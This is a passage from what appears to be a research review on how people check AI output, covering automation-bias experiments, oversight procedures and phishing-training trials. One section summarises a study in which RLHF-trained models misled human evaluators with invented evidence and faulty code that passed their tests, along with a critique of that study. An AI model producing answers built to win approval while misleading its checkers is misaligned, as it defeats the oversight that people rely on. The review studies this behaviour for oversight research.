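Chen and colleagues' experiment offers some evidence on whether such lessons help people detect fakes from a different generator. All the fakes in the lessons came from StyleGAN3, a face generator, but half of the fakes in the test came from its predecessor, StyleGAN2. The published averages imply that the share of fakes detected rose from about 36% to 59% for StyleGAN2 and from about 68% to 84% for StyleGAN3. After allowing for the extra false alarms, the gain in sensitivity was about the same for both. Because the StyleGAN2 faces remained much harder to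 detect, Chen and colleagues concluded that the skill had carried over poorly, but those faces had been harder from the start.

So training on one model can help people check another, at least when the two are closely related. Working checkers face the opposite order, though, because they train on an old model and then check output from a new one. None of these image experiments tested people on a generator released after their training. Another team has taught people in under an hour to spot AI faces by drawing attention to differences in overall impression, such as how emotional a face looks, according to UVic's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in battle against deepfake fraud*. The team has yet to find out whether the training works on faces from other generators, according to the University of Aberdeen's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud*.

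Onboarding will probably go out of date faster, because its lessons describe one system's weaknesses in detail. Suppose the clerk learns that the tool often gets deadlines wrong in reopened claims, and a new version fixes this but starts to mix up two kinds of allowance. The clerk will spend time checking deadlines that are now right and have no reason to check the allowances. Mozannar and colleagues acknowledge that inaccurate recommendations could make people's decisions worse. To keep the course current, the office would have to test each new version on cases with known answers before teaching anyone where it fails. Comparing every deadline with the case file is slower, but it works whichever model wrote the letter.

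## Comparisons of subject experts and novices

A clerk who knows the benefit rules can use them to check a letter from any AI model. A short AI course does not teach those rules, so an office that relies on one depends on what its staff already know. Several experiments have tested how much such knowledge helps people catch AI errors. Most gave the same AI advice, some of it wrong, to people with more and less experience of a subject.

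### Tutors and online participants

*AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 47 trained tutors with 48 people recruited online. Participants read tutors' responses to students who had just solved a maths problem, and judged whether each response was effective praise, meaning praise that is specific and credits effort, not talent. Each participant judged 20 responses without AI and 80 with a label from GPT-4, and 80% of those labels were correct. The label came alone, with written reasoning, with key words highlighted, or with both. Each pair of figures in the table gives the tutors' result first.

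| What people saw | Errors where the AI was wrong | Errors where the AI was right |
|---|---|---|
| No label | 51.6% v 53.6% | 25.1% v 22.3% |
| Label only | 66.0% v 75.5% | 20.6% v 13.4% |
| Label and reasoning | 75.0% v 79.7% | 15.6% v 11.5% |
| Label and highlights | 65.4% v 79.2% | 20.2% v 9.9% |
| Label, highlights and reasoning | 71.8% v 83.9% | 16.0% v 8.3% |

With the label alone, tutors followed 66% of the wrong labels, compared with 75.5% for the online participants. They also followed wrong labels less often than the online participants in both versions with highlights. With written reasoning and no highlights, the difference between the groups could easily be due to chance. The tutors followed most of the wrong labels in every version.

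Following the AI explains only some of those errors. Even without seeing a label, both groups misjudged about half of the cases that GPT-4 got wrong, so these cases were evidently hard for people too. Seeing the wrong label raised the error rate on such cases by about 14 percentage points for the tutors and about 22 for the online participants.

The tutors overruled the AI more readily than the online participants did, but they were no better at telling when it was wrong, so they also rejected more of the right labels. With the label alone, d′ comes to about 0.41 for the tutors and 0.42 for the online participants. In the other three versions, the two groups' d′ values differ by at most 0.04.

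The tutors may not have been experts for the purposes of this comparison. Their average age was 22, and without AI they judged 69.6% of the responses correctly, compared with 71.4% for the online participants. Everyone had started with a short lesson on effective praise, which may have taught the online participants most of what the tutors knew about it, although nobody tested them before the lesson. If it did, brief training in a narrow part of a subject can bring a novice to a practitioner's level, at least on the same day.

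### Doctors with more and less experience

Experience varies more in medicine. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 breast X-rays on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a scan looks. For each scan, they saw a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

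Radiologists' experience hardly mattered when the AI's suggestion was right. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time, moderately experienced ones 81.3% and very experienced ones 82.3%. When the suggestion was wrong, those figures fell to 19.8%, 24.8% and 45.5%. A hospital that looked only at cases the AI got right would therefore miss most of the gap between inexperienced and very experienced radiologists.

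The very experienced radiologists still misjudged more than half of the wrongly labelled scans. It is unclear how many of those errors the AI caused, because nobody rated the scans without a suggestion and the 12 scans may have been hard. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) adds that the AI was simulated, so the results should not be assumed to apply directly to real clinics.

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels, in 20 brain scans. They read each scan once with a commercial AI system and once without, at least four weeks apart. The system had marked a harmless spot as an aneurysm in half of the scans.

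When the AI wrongly marked a spot as an aneurysm, the inexperienced readers rated that spot as certainly clear 23% of the time, compared with 63% without AI. The moderately experienced readers went from 60% without AI to 47% with it, a change that could be due to chance, and the very experienced readers stayed at 63%. But the AI also raised the share of real aneurysms that the inexperienced readers found from 69% to 100%, so telling them to distrust it might have done more harm than good. There were three readers at each level, so one unusual reader could change these results substantially.

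An experienced reader can dismiss a spot the AI has marked, but it is harder to notice one it has not marked. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tested ten readers from the British breast-screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 cases without AI and, six weeks later, with it. On the 14 cancers that the AI had missed, the median reader's detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it.

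With the AI, the same readers did better on its false alarms, correctly clearing 39% of them, up from 21% without it. Eye-tracking showed that they paused on fewer places per second when looking at the cancers the AI had missed. Everyone read without AI first, and the researchers had filled the set with the AI's failures, including 14 missed cancers out of 40, so the drop may be a different size in normal screening. Paola Clauser of the Medical University of Vienna, in an editorial quoted in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, calls for particular care in preparing young radiologists, and these results suggest that older ones need it too.

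This pattern matches the result from the simulated spacecraft, where operators who had learned to question a wrong diagnosis did not monitor the system more closely when no alarm sounded. A benefits officer with 20 years' service should be good at spotting a wrong rule in an AI-written letter, but may not notice that the letter leaves out a second allowance unless something prompts them to look for it.

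Other medical experiments find that experience helps. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching* (2025), wrong feedback reduced accuracy by 9.6% among radiography students and 4.3% among qualified radiographers. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* (2025), doctors and medical students received advice on ear infections. An index of automation bias, where values above 1 mean the AI was misleading people, fell steadily from 1.4 among students to 0.9 among doctors with at least 11 years' experience. An index of sticking to one's own mistakes also fell, from 1.1 to 0.68. Unlike the tutors, the more experienced doctors seem to have been better at telling good advice from bad, not just harder to persuade.

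In other studies, experts do reject good advice. According to *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), earlier research generally finds that experts follow AI too little and novices follow it too much. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (2025), a study of esophagus examinations, non-experts were more likely than experts to correct a mistake after seeing a correct AI suggestion.

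Findings in the wider literature are more mixed. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies with at least 30 decision-makers each, which excludes the small experiments on mammograms and aneurysms. Nine studies found that AI improved experts' and non-experts' performance about equally, six found that it helped non-experts more, and two found that it helped experts more. Of ten studies that recorded whether people followed the AI's advice, five found that experts followed it less often and five found no clear relationship. Only two reported that experts were less likely to follow wrong advice in particular.

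Some of the experts' apparent advantage may come from caring more about the result. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) notes that many experiments that found strong automation bias used online workers, who were paid by the task and had no stake in the subject. Studies that gave experts a realistic version of their own work found much weaker bias or none. Those experts differed from the online workers in both knowledge and motivation, so either or both could explain why they showed less bias.

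Even people who know the right answer don't always act on it. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), trainee radiologists saw wrong AI estimates of cancer risk. In 19.4% of the cases where they had put the scan in the right category, they still changed the patient's care to fit the AI's estimate. Fear of legal trouble may be one reason, and more knowledge would not remove it. Two radiologists in the aneurysm study said this fear would make them feel obliged to follow up an AI finding they doubted.

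### Answers trained to win approval

In all these experiments, the AI's mistakes were either ordinary or planted by researchers. Developers also train language models on human approval, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, a second program learns to predict the ratings, and the model learns to produce answers that score well. If raters tend to approve of answers that merely look right, the model can learn to produce those.

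*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with two small models that are long out of date. In one task, 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was right. They could see the passage, the model's choice and its argument. In the other task, ten students experienced in Python programming had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run it on their own test cases.

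RLHF barely improved the models' answers but made them harder for people to judge. On the reading task, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41% to 65% with one version of the training and from 47% to 70% with another. On the programming task, it rose from 30% to 48%. With the first version, people's overall error rate on the reading task reached 58.5%, which is worse than chance. People put in at least as much effort on the later answers. The readers used their full three minutes both before and after RLHF, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests.

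After RLHF, the programmers' usual shortcuts stopped working. They tended to look first for common mistakes and then try a few simple tests, but the model now made fewer of those mistakes, and its faulty programs often passed every test the programmers wrote. On the reading task, the model invented evidence or chose quotations that supported the wrong answer. Quick checks by experienced people and courses on what AI errors look like both depend on errors having familiar signs.

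In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code and found what they consider major bugs. During training on the reading task, the model received only the first 482 tokens (pieces of words) of passages that averaged about 5,000. The program that scored its answers was given none of the passage. The model usually had no way to find the right answer, so it could learn only to sound convincing. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full text and used a newer model, training made the answers more accurate.

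The critics repeated only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the tests with people. Wen and colleagues replied that cutting texts short is common in practice, and that a scorer without the passage stands in for people who lack the time to read it. The criticism weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF produces misleading models, but not the finding that people who saw those answers judged them less accurately. The experiment shows that competent evaluators with ten minutes could still be misled. It cannot show whether real experts would have been, because it did not compare evaluators of different ability.

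### The dispute over subject knowledge

Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement*, call subject expertise "the scarce input" and skill with AI tools "a learnable complement". They argue that displaced workers should build on the trade they know because, for example, a former paralegal who understands contracts can catch a clause that an AI has invented. They base this argument on a model of which jobs AI could take over, and did not test how well anyone checks AI output.

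The medical evidence moderately supports the first half of their claim. Experience usually reduced the harm from wrong advice, but a lot of harm remained, and experience did little to help clinicians find cancers that the AI had failed to mark. The second half is true of operating an AI tool, which people learn quickly, but this evidence doesn't support it for catching the tool's mistakes. In the few studies of AI knowledge in Jackson and colleagues' review, that knowledge had no effect on clinicians' performance or made it worse, and wrong advice still misled the physicians in Pakistan after 20 hours of AI training.

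The opposing view is that checking is a general habit. A short course could teach people to look for evidence, compare it with a claim and ask what is missing, and they could then do this in any field. The French workshop offers some support for this view, since its pupils asked more follow-up questions in science after practising on other subjects.

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) set physicians a harder test, in which they could draw on any general habits from their training but not on their subject knowledge. In the study, 105 physicians treated 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI had classed half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. The classification was worthless, because 70% of patients in both classes recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The physicians decided whether to treat each patient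 and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered, so they had the information they needed to discover that the classification was worthless.

In the first experiment, physicians gave a drug to 89% of the patients in the "highly sensitive" class and 56% of the others. They rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the "highly sensitive" class and 51 for the others, when the correct rating for both was 50. In a second experiment, with 118 physicians, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The physicians still rated its effectiveness at 68 for one class and 47 for the other. Members of the public had made the same mistakes in an earlier version of the task.

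The advice also limited what the physicians could learn. In the first experiment, they gave the drug to so many of the "highly sensitive" patients that only about three in 30 went without it, too few to show the drug's effect. A clerk who opens the case file only when the AI tool marks a letter as doubtful will likewise learn little about the letters it doesn't mark.

Vinas and colleagues point out that deferring to a classification system can be sensible when a doctor knows nothing about the disease. They also suggest that doctors trained in clinical research might do better, but nobody has tested this. Still, years of professional training did not give the physicians a habit of checking that worked on unfamiliar diseases. That is evidence against a short course producing one, although the physicians' training was not aimed at checking AI. A fairer comparison would give experts and novices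 the same checking course, then test both groups in a subject they know and one they don't.

On current evidence, subject knowledge protects better against false statements than a habit of consulting the record. That habit helps most when the record contains the answer, such as when a case file lists a deadline.

### When the AI is more accurate than the checker

Subject experts can also be less accurate than the AI. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) reports that Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, correctly diagnosed up to 85% of a set of *New England Journal of Medicine* cases. The 21 American and British doctors who tried such cases got 19.9% right, according to The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*.

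That contest put the doctors at a disadvantage, because they were all generalists and had no search engines, textbooks or colleagues to consult, as The Stack notes. They also worked without AI, so the result does not show how well they would have checked the system's diagnoses, and confirming a diagnosis can be much easier than thinking of it.

AI agents also do well on expert work in physics. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 50 unpublished research-level problems without human hints, and concluded that the best agents can accurately do the concrete calculations such research needs. When an expert disagrees with an AI this capable, the expert may be wrong.

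*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) re-examined 98 expert-written physics questions that a model had apparently answered wrongly. The model was at fault in eight cases. The other apparent failures came from errors in the test itself (86) or in the grading (four). In another set of 50 expert-written questions, 30 contained errors. These graduate-level and research problems are very different from a benefits letter, but errors in an answer key also matter for a checking course, because a wrong key will teach people to reject correct outputs.

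The tutoring study shows that a less accurate checker can make results worse. Accepting all of GPT-4's labels would have given 80% accuracy, but with the label alone the tutors reached 70.3% and the online participants 74.2%. In every 100 judgements, the tutors corrected about seven wrong labels and overturned about 16 right ones. Overruling the AI on a yes-or-no question improves accuracy only if more than half of the overruled labels are wrong, and fewer than a third of the labels the tutors overruled were wrong.

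If an office's AI is that accurate, telling staff to change less might improve its letters. But the office would also lose the corrections staff get right, and some errors do far more damage than others. A checker who reasons less well than the AI can still be useful by knowing something the AI was never given, such as a new address the claimant reported by phone.

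## Experiments that change how the checking is done

An office can change the checking task instead of training the checkers. It could display the deadline from the case file next to the deadline in the AI's letter, so that even a clerk who knew nothing about AI or benefits could see whether they matched. A better procedure might improve checking when a short course cannot, or it might help people apply what a course taught them.

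### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Cognitive forcing means adding a step that makes people think before they can accept an answer. It began in fields such as medicine and aviation, with checklists and pauses to reconsider a diagnosis. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) describes a 2021 experiment in which Buçinca and colleagues tested three versions with an AI adviser. Some people had to give their own answer before they saw the AI's, some had to wait for it, and others saw it only if they asked. When the AI was wrong, these people followed it less often than people who simply saw its answer with an explanation or a note about its uncertainty. They did about as well as that group when the AI was right, so the extra step had not just made them distrust the AI.

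Deciding first has drawbacks, though. In a study of medical diagnosis by Cabitza and colleagues, also in the review, doctors who saw the AI's advice first became more accurate overall, but wrong advice also influenced them more. Doctors who decided first sometimes clung to their own judgement and sometimes trusted the AI too much later. Cao and colleagues found that people relied more on the AI when they had less time for the final decision, and trusted themselves more when they had longer to study the problem beforehand.

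A benefits clerk can't write every letter before reading the AI's version, but could first copy the deadline from the case file. This might prevent the "looking but not seeing" of the Berlin experiments. It would help less if the clerk were new to the subject and didn't know the rule. For example, a clerk who didn't know that age affects the travel deduction would first decide that the deduction was valid, and the AI's draft would then confirm the mistake.

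### Questions about an AI's plan

In January 2026, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues reported an experiment with forcing on longer pieces of work. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, such as tidying up meeting minutes, each with an AI's plan and a draft based on it. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step, which carried over into the draft.

After reading the plan and the draft, one group had to pick a step and say what the AI had assumed. Another had to choose the most important step and say what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and the control group clicked "Proceed". Everyone then wrote feedback, which the researchers compared with the planted errors. Ghosh and colleagues report how the groups ranked on over-reliance and under-reliance, and they give accuracy as percentages, statistically adjusted for differences between people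 and tasks.

| Question | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Accuracy before adjustment | Accuracy after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | In between | Highest | Third | 52% |
| What did the AI assume? | Lowest | Lowest | Highest | 33% |
| What if a step failed? | Highest | Second highest | Lowest | 58% |
| Both | In between | Second lowest | Second | 42% |

Ghosh and colleagues conclude that asking about assumptions reduced over-reliance the most. However, the only reliable difference in over-reliance was between the two questions when each was asked alone. Asking either question, or both together, did not clearly reduce either kind of mistake compared with asking no question.

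The adjusted accuracy figures also reverse the original order, although Ghosh and colleagues call the two analyses consistent. The adjusted analysis may have counted mistakes as successes, because it also makes the tasks with planted errors look easier, when people did worse on them. If so, asking about assumptions more than halved the odds of a mistake compared with asking nothing. As published, the results are too contradictory for an employer to rely on.

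### Explanations and evidence

Romeo and Conti conclude from 35 experiments that having an AI explain its output may make it more acceptable to users but often fails to make their decisions more accurate or reduce automation bias. In one experiment, heat maps that highlighted parts of a breast X-ray improved radiologists' accuracy only when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the maps tended to encourage radiologists to find disease that wasn't there. In other experiments, complicated explanations added to people's mental workload, and very simple ones left them most likely to follow bad advice.

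Explanations did help in the hardest mazes tested by Vasconcelos and colleagues, where people could see the AI's mistakes for themselves. Romeo and Conti report that non-experts relied less on wrong AI predictions when Dikmen and Burns gave them some knowledge of the subject. For the clerk, a note on the benefit rule could be more useful than the AI's explanation of it.

Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, compared explanations in a fact-checking task where everyone could read the evidence. They showed 208 people eight claims, each with an AI's verdict, a certainty score and two source documents that opened with a click. Half the verdicts were wrong. One group also read the AI's reasons for its verdict, another read the reasons for its level of certainty, and the control group got no explanation. For each claim, people chose whether to use the verdict or do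 more research.

The explanations made no reliable difference to whether people used the verdict or chose more research. People used 39% of the wrong verdicts when they saw reasons for the verdict, 32% when they saw reasons for the certainty score and 36% when they saw neither. They used 71% to 76% of the right ones. If choosing more research counts as flagging the verdict, d′ is about 1.0 in all three groups.

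The explanations did reduce how much people read. In the group without one, 83% of people opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the groups with explanations. Even the lower figures are high compared with earlier studies, in which people followed only 10% to 28% of links to outside sources. Warren and colleagues had put the documents in the same window as the verdict, which probably helped. Caseworkers using the Home Office's asylum summaries had no such help, because the summaries didn't include references to the transcript.

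Every group had the documents, so the experiment can't show how much the evidence itself helped. Warren and colleagues had removed the names of the sources, and some participants judged the evidence poorly, treating statistics as a sign that a document was credible.

### Hiding the verdict

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) studied amplified oversight, which means using AI to help people supervise AI systems. People recruited online judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. A second AI, the assistant, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and reached a verdict. The researchers varied how much of this people saw, comparing evidence shown with and without the verdict.

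The assistant judged 87.7% of all the sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for people working alone. Jain and colleagues therefore focused on the 280 sentences with the lowest assistant confidence, on which its accuracy was only 60.5%. The table shows how often people judged those sentences correctly.

| What people saw | Assistant's verdict right | Assistant's verdict wrong | All 280 sentences |
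|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

(The 45% is a calculation from the other figures in its row and the assistant's accuracy.)

The evidence helped people when the assistant was right and did no detectable harm when the assistant was wrong. Adding the reasoning and the verdict helped more when the assistant was right, but caused many more mistakes when it was wrong. A verdict alone also helped when the assistant was right, and any harm when it was wrong was too small to be statistically clear. Another version showed people the assistant's arguments for both sides, which caused no clear over-reliance but didn't improve accuracy.

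Everyone who used the assistant had read warnings that it could be wrong, so warnings did not prevent the harm from the full display. A bonus did not prevent it either. Jain and colleagues offered some people a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they got at least 80% of their judgements right, and those people still followed wrong verdicts. In the maze experiments, however, larger rewards reduced over-reliance.

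These figures may overstate how safe the evidence display is. As Jain and colleagues point out, the assistant could find sound evidence and still reach a wrong verdict, and people could then use the evidence to correct it. They would be less likely to correct it if the search had found only misleading pages.

Hiding the verdict also means giving up some good advice. At the rates in the table, people do better overall without the verdict only if the assistant is right less than about 74% of the time. Above that accuracy, they gain more from its correct verdicts than they lose from its mistakes. An office might still hide the verdict if the few mistakes were very harmful, such as letters that wrongly stopped a payment.

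### Two answers, or many small questions

An AI can also give people more than one answer to compare. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) showed people the two answers that GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, rated most likely, with a short explanation of each. The questions covered expert knowledge, fact-finding, long documents and deception. On the questions where the AI was least confident, people alone got 28.4% right, the AI got 37.7%, and people who saw the two answers got 38.3%.

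Most of that gain came from people accepting good suggestions. Accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on questions the AI had answered correctly, but by only 5.3 points on those it had got wrong, and the smaller rise could be due to chance. People tended to settle on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was right.

Xu and colleagues also tried splitting each question into parts, about nine on average. The AI gave people the parts it was least sure of, about a fifth of the total, and then combined all the answers. Accuracy rose by 25 points on questions about long texts, 18 points on a test of expert academic knowledge and 10 points on questions that required searching for facts. But it fell by 41.7 points on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. These figures are rough because each test contributed few questions. GPQA Diamond supplied only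 about 15, and the researchers set some of those aside to tune their method.

Splitting did not improve the detection of deception, because the AI split up the wrong question. For a conversation about gardening, it might write questions about the gardening advice, when the task was to decide whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously. A list of small checks for the clerk could fail in the same way if it covered every date, name and sum in a letter but included no check for omissions. An office that writes its own list can add that check, but a clerk would still need the case file and some knowledge of the rules to carry it out.

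### Training and procedure together

None of these studies randomly assigned people to a course, a new procedure, both or neither. Without all four groups, researchers can't tell whether a course adds anything once the procedure is good, or whether a procedure works only for people who have had some training.

Skitka's flight-simulator experiment came closest to testing training together with a change in how checking is done, because it combined different briefings with an on-screen reminder to verify the aid's instructions. The reminder made no difference, but it left the checking procedure unchanged. The trial with 72 physicians showed that a better display can help people who have already taken an AI course, but it included no untrained physicians, who might have gained more or less.

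A later round of the study by Jain and colleagues hints that the evidence display helps less once raters have practice. By then, many of the raters had done several rounds of fact-checking. Without help, they judged 74.1% of the 280 difficult sentences correctly, up from 67.3% earlier. The evidence display had produced a gain of about the same size among less practised raters, but now it made no reliable difference, and the full display with a confidence score reduced accuracy to 70.0%.

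This suggests that practice and evidence may be substitutes, at least in fact-checking, where experienced raters can presumably find good evidence themselves. But Jain and colleagues did not assign anyone to practise, and the better raters may simply have been more likely to come back. The raters had also practised the task itself, which is very different from taking a general AI course. Still, the result is a reason for an office to test a display again once its staff have become good at the work.

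### Time, annoyance and a second AI

Every form of help that Jain and colleagues tested made people slower. Search results alone took the most time, and evidence took longer than several of the other displays. If reading the evidence added one minute to each letter, a clerk with 300 letters would need five more hours. Unless the office provided that time, the clerk might learn to click past the evidence.

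People may also dislike the procedures that help them most. In the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, people preferred the simple explanations to the forcing steps that reduced their over-reliance. Ghosh and colleagues found that people rated the two questions together as more helpful than either alone, though combining them brought no clear gain in accuracy. One of the 12 people they interviewed said the question about a failed step "interrupted my thought process", and another found the question about assumptions "more annoying than helpful". An office that chose its procedure by staff survey could easily pick a less effective one.

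Sending people only the outputs in which an AI has low confidence would reduce the time and annoyance, but the office would then depend on that confidence to flag possible errors. This worked fairly well for Jain and colleagues, who raised accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3% by accepting the assistant's confident verdicts and taking a majority vote of unaided people on the rest. In a later round, when people had the evidence display, accuracy reached 91.3%, although some of them had also had more practice. Xu and colleagues gained only 0.4 points from a similar arrangement, because the AI was often just as confident when it was wrong. On the deception questions, its confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

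Xu and colleagues warn that a second AI can also have the same blind spots as the first. In Jain and colleagues' study, both the sentences and the assistant came from Google's Gemini models. The quotations were word for word from real web pages, which rules out invented evidence but not misleading selection. If the AI that drafts a benefits letter overlooks a second allowance, an AI that gathers evidence for each sentence in the letter may miss it too, because no sentence mentions it.

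Some procedures need no second AI. Ordinary office software can copy a deadline from the case file and display it beside the draft, regardless of which model wrote the letter. This works only for facts the office stores in a fixed place, so it would not help with omissions from an asylum summary.

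## Field trials of short training across whole workforces

An employer can send everyone on a short course without changing how they check work. The best evidence on whether this works comes from training against phishing, which is fraudulent email that imitates a trusted sender to make people click a harmful link or give away a password. Like mistakes in AI output, phishing emails are rare and plausible, and employees have to notice them while doing other work. Many organisations use embedded training, in which they send staff simulated phishing emails and anyone who clicks the link lands on a page that explains the mistake. Because the employer controls both the emails and the lessons, it can give the lessons to randomly chosen employees and count who clicks next time.

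### A trial in a hospital system

Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, studied 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large American healthcare organisation. Over eight months in 2023, each employee received one simulated phishing email a month from a set of ten. Employees failed if they clicked the link. The organisation randomly assigned them to five groups of about 3,950. After clicking, one group saw only an error page. The other four saw lessons, with each group getting a different combination of format (a page of advice or a question-and-answer exercise) and content (general or based on the email that had fooled them). The table shows failure rates for six of the ten emails.

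| Subject of the email | Untrained group | Range across the four trained groups |
|---|---|---|
| Suspended Outlook account | 1.6% | 1.5–2.4% |
| Problem with a login | 3.4% | 1.0–1.3% |
| Document to sign | 11.1% | 9.8–10.2% |
| Building evacuation | 11.7% | 8.3–9.3% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 16.4–20.1% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 29.9–32.0% |

Across all ten emails, the trained groups' average failure rate was 1.7 percentage points lower than the untrained group's. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it may slightly overstate the benefit of training. In a statistical model that adjusted for the month and the choice of email, the odds of failing were 9.5% lower after training, which is equivalent to a drop of closer to one percentage point.

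The choice of email affected clicks far more than the training did. An employer that sent the vacation email in January and the Outlook email in June would see clicks fall by over 90%, and might credit a course it ran in between. To find out that the course had little effect, the employer would need to compare the trained workers with an untrained group that got the same emails.

All employees also had to take a yearly online security course with videos and quizzes. Those who had finished it within the month before a simulated email arrived failed at about the same rate as those who were overdue. Because the course was mandatory, Ho and colleagues could not compare people who took it with people who never had. Still, the similar failure rates are evidence against a benefit that wears off over time, since people who had just taken the course should then have done better.

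Embedded training also reaches few people at a time. In a typical month, about 10% of employees clicked, so the other 90% got no lesson. Many of them needed one, because 56% of employees clicked at least once over the eight months.

### Lessons that few people finished

Over half of the lesson sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. They completed 23% of first sessions and 24% of later ones, so they were not simply tired of the lessons. Grant Ho says in the University of Chicago's *New study reveals gaps in common types of cybersecurity training* that employees see security as a secondary goal, so it is not surprising that they try to leave the page.

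The lessons may therefore have been good but unread. Employees who had completed an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to fail later than those who had been given one and not completed it. But employees chose whether to finish, and those who did may have been more careful to begin with. Ho and colleagues reply that careful people should also have finished the pages of advice, yet each additional page that someone completed was associated with an 18.5% higher chance of failing.

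That reply is reasonable but not conclusive. Employees had to answer every question to finish an interactive lesson, but they could finish a page by scrolling to the end and pressing a button. The people who finished interactive lessons may therefore have been more careful to begin with. Comparing whole groups avoids this selection effect, and there the format made almost no difference. The four trained groups' average failure rates, calculated from the published figures, all fall between 11.9% and 12.2%.

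### Reminders and lessons

An earlier trial found that embedded training made employees more likely to fall for phishing. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, followed 14,733 employees of a large company for 15 months and sent each one eight simulated phishing emails. Half of the employees saw a lesson page if they took a dangerous step, such as entering a password. That half took 2,730 dangerous steps (about 4.6% of emails), compared with 2,155 (about 3.7%) for the other half.

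The lesson page may have reassured people. In a questionnaire, 43% of those who remembered the page agreed that seeing it had made them feel safe, and 40% agreed that the company was protecting them from bad emails. Only 151 people completed the questionnaire, so this is a plausible explanation at best. An AI course could have the same side effect if staff took it to mean that their employer had the tool's mistakes under control.

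Warnings on the emails worked much better. Employees who saw a short notice that an email looked suspicious took 998 dangerous steps, compared with 2,994 for those who saw no notice. A longer notice with reasons did no better than the short one. However, the company put notices only on its simulated emails, so every email with a notice was fake. A real filter would also mark some genuine emails, and people might learn to ignore the notices.

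*Content, Nudges and Incentives* (Lain, Jost and colleagues, 2024), a later study by the same research group, tested which part of embedded training makes it effective. A Swiss company sent three simulated phishing emails to 4,554 employees over six weeks. Some employees who fell for one saw a lesson page. Others instead received an email the next morning saying they had failed a test and would have to take training if they failed again. Employees in the control group never learned that they had been fooled.

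Among employees who fell for at least one email, 7.9% of the control group fell for all three, compared with 0.7% of those offered the lesson and 1.5% of those who got the morning email. The morning email did at least as well as the lesson, and employees who got it clicked on fewer links. Lain and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from the reminder, not the content of the lesson. But the morning email was more than a reminder, because it also contained a threat and went to the employee's manager.

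Interviews with 25 of the employees support the idea that employees lacked attention more than knowledge. Almost none had read the lesson, and some who had fallen for every phishing email could recite the rules for spotting one. They blamed the number of emails they had to get through. Mandatory training did not clearly help those who failed twice, but only about 20 people in the morning-email group had failed twice, too few for a reliable test. Offering a box of chocolates for reporting a phishing email made no difference.

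*Going Spear Phishing* (Caputo, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2014) also found no clear benefit from a lesson. The researchers sent three simulated phishing emails, about three months apart, to 1,359 employees of an organisation in Washington, DC. Everyone who clicked learned that the email was fake, but only some also saw a lesson on how to recognise one. Of those who clicked the first time, 34% of the people given a lesson clicked again, compared with 36% of the others.

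Caputo and colleagues estimated that reading the lesson took more than a minute. By the third email, the typical trainee kept the lesson open for about half that time. Some people had closed it at once because they thought it was part of the attack. In interviews, people who had clicked said they were interested in the subject of the email or had not been paying attention. Almost everyone interviewed could describe sensible ways to judge a link.

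These trials suggest that finding out about a mistake helps at least as much as the explanation that comes with it. The benefit may also be short-lived. The three emails in the Swiss trial arrived within six weeks, while those in the two trials without a benefit were further apart. Lain and colleagues think the benefit fades because people become less alert.

### Lessons for everyone

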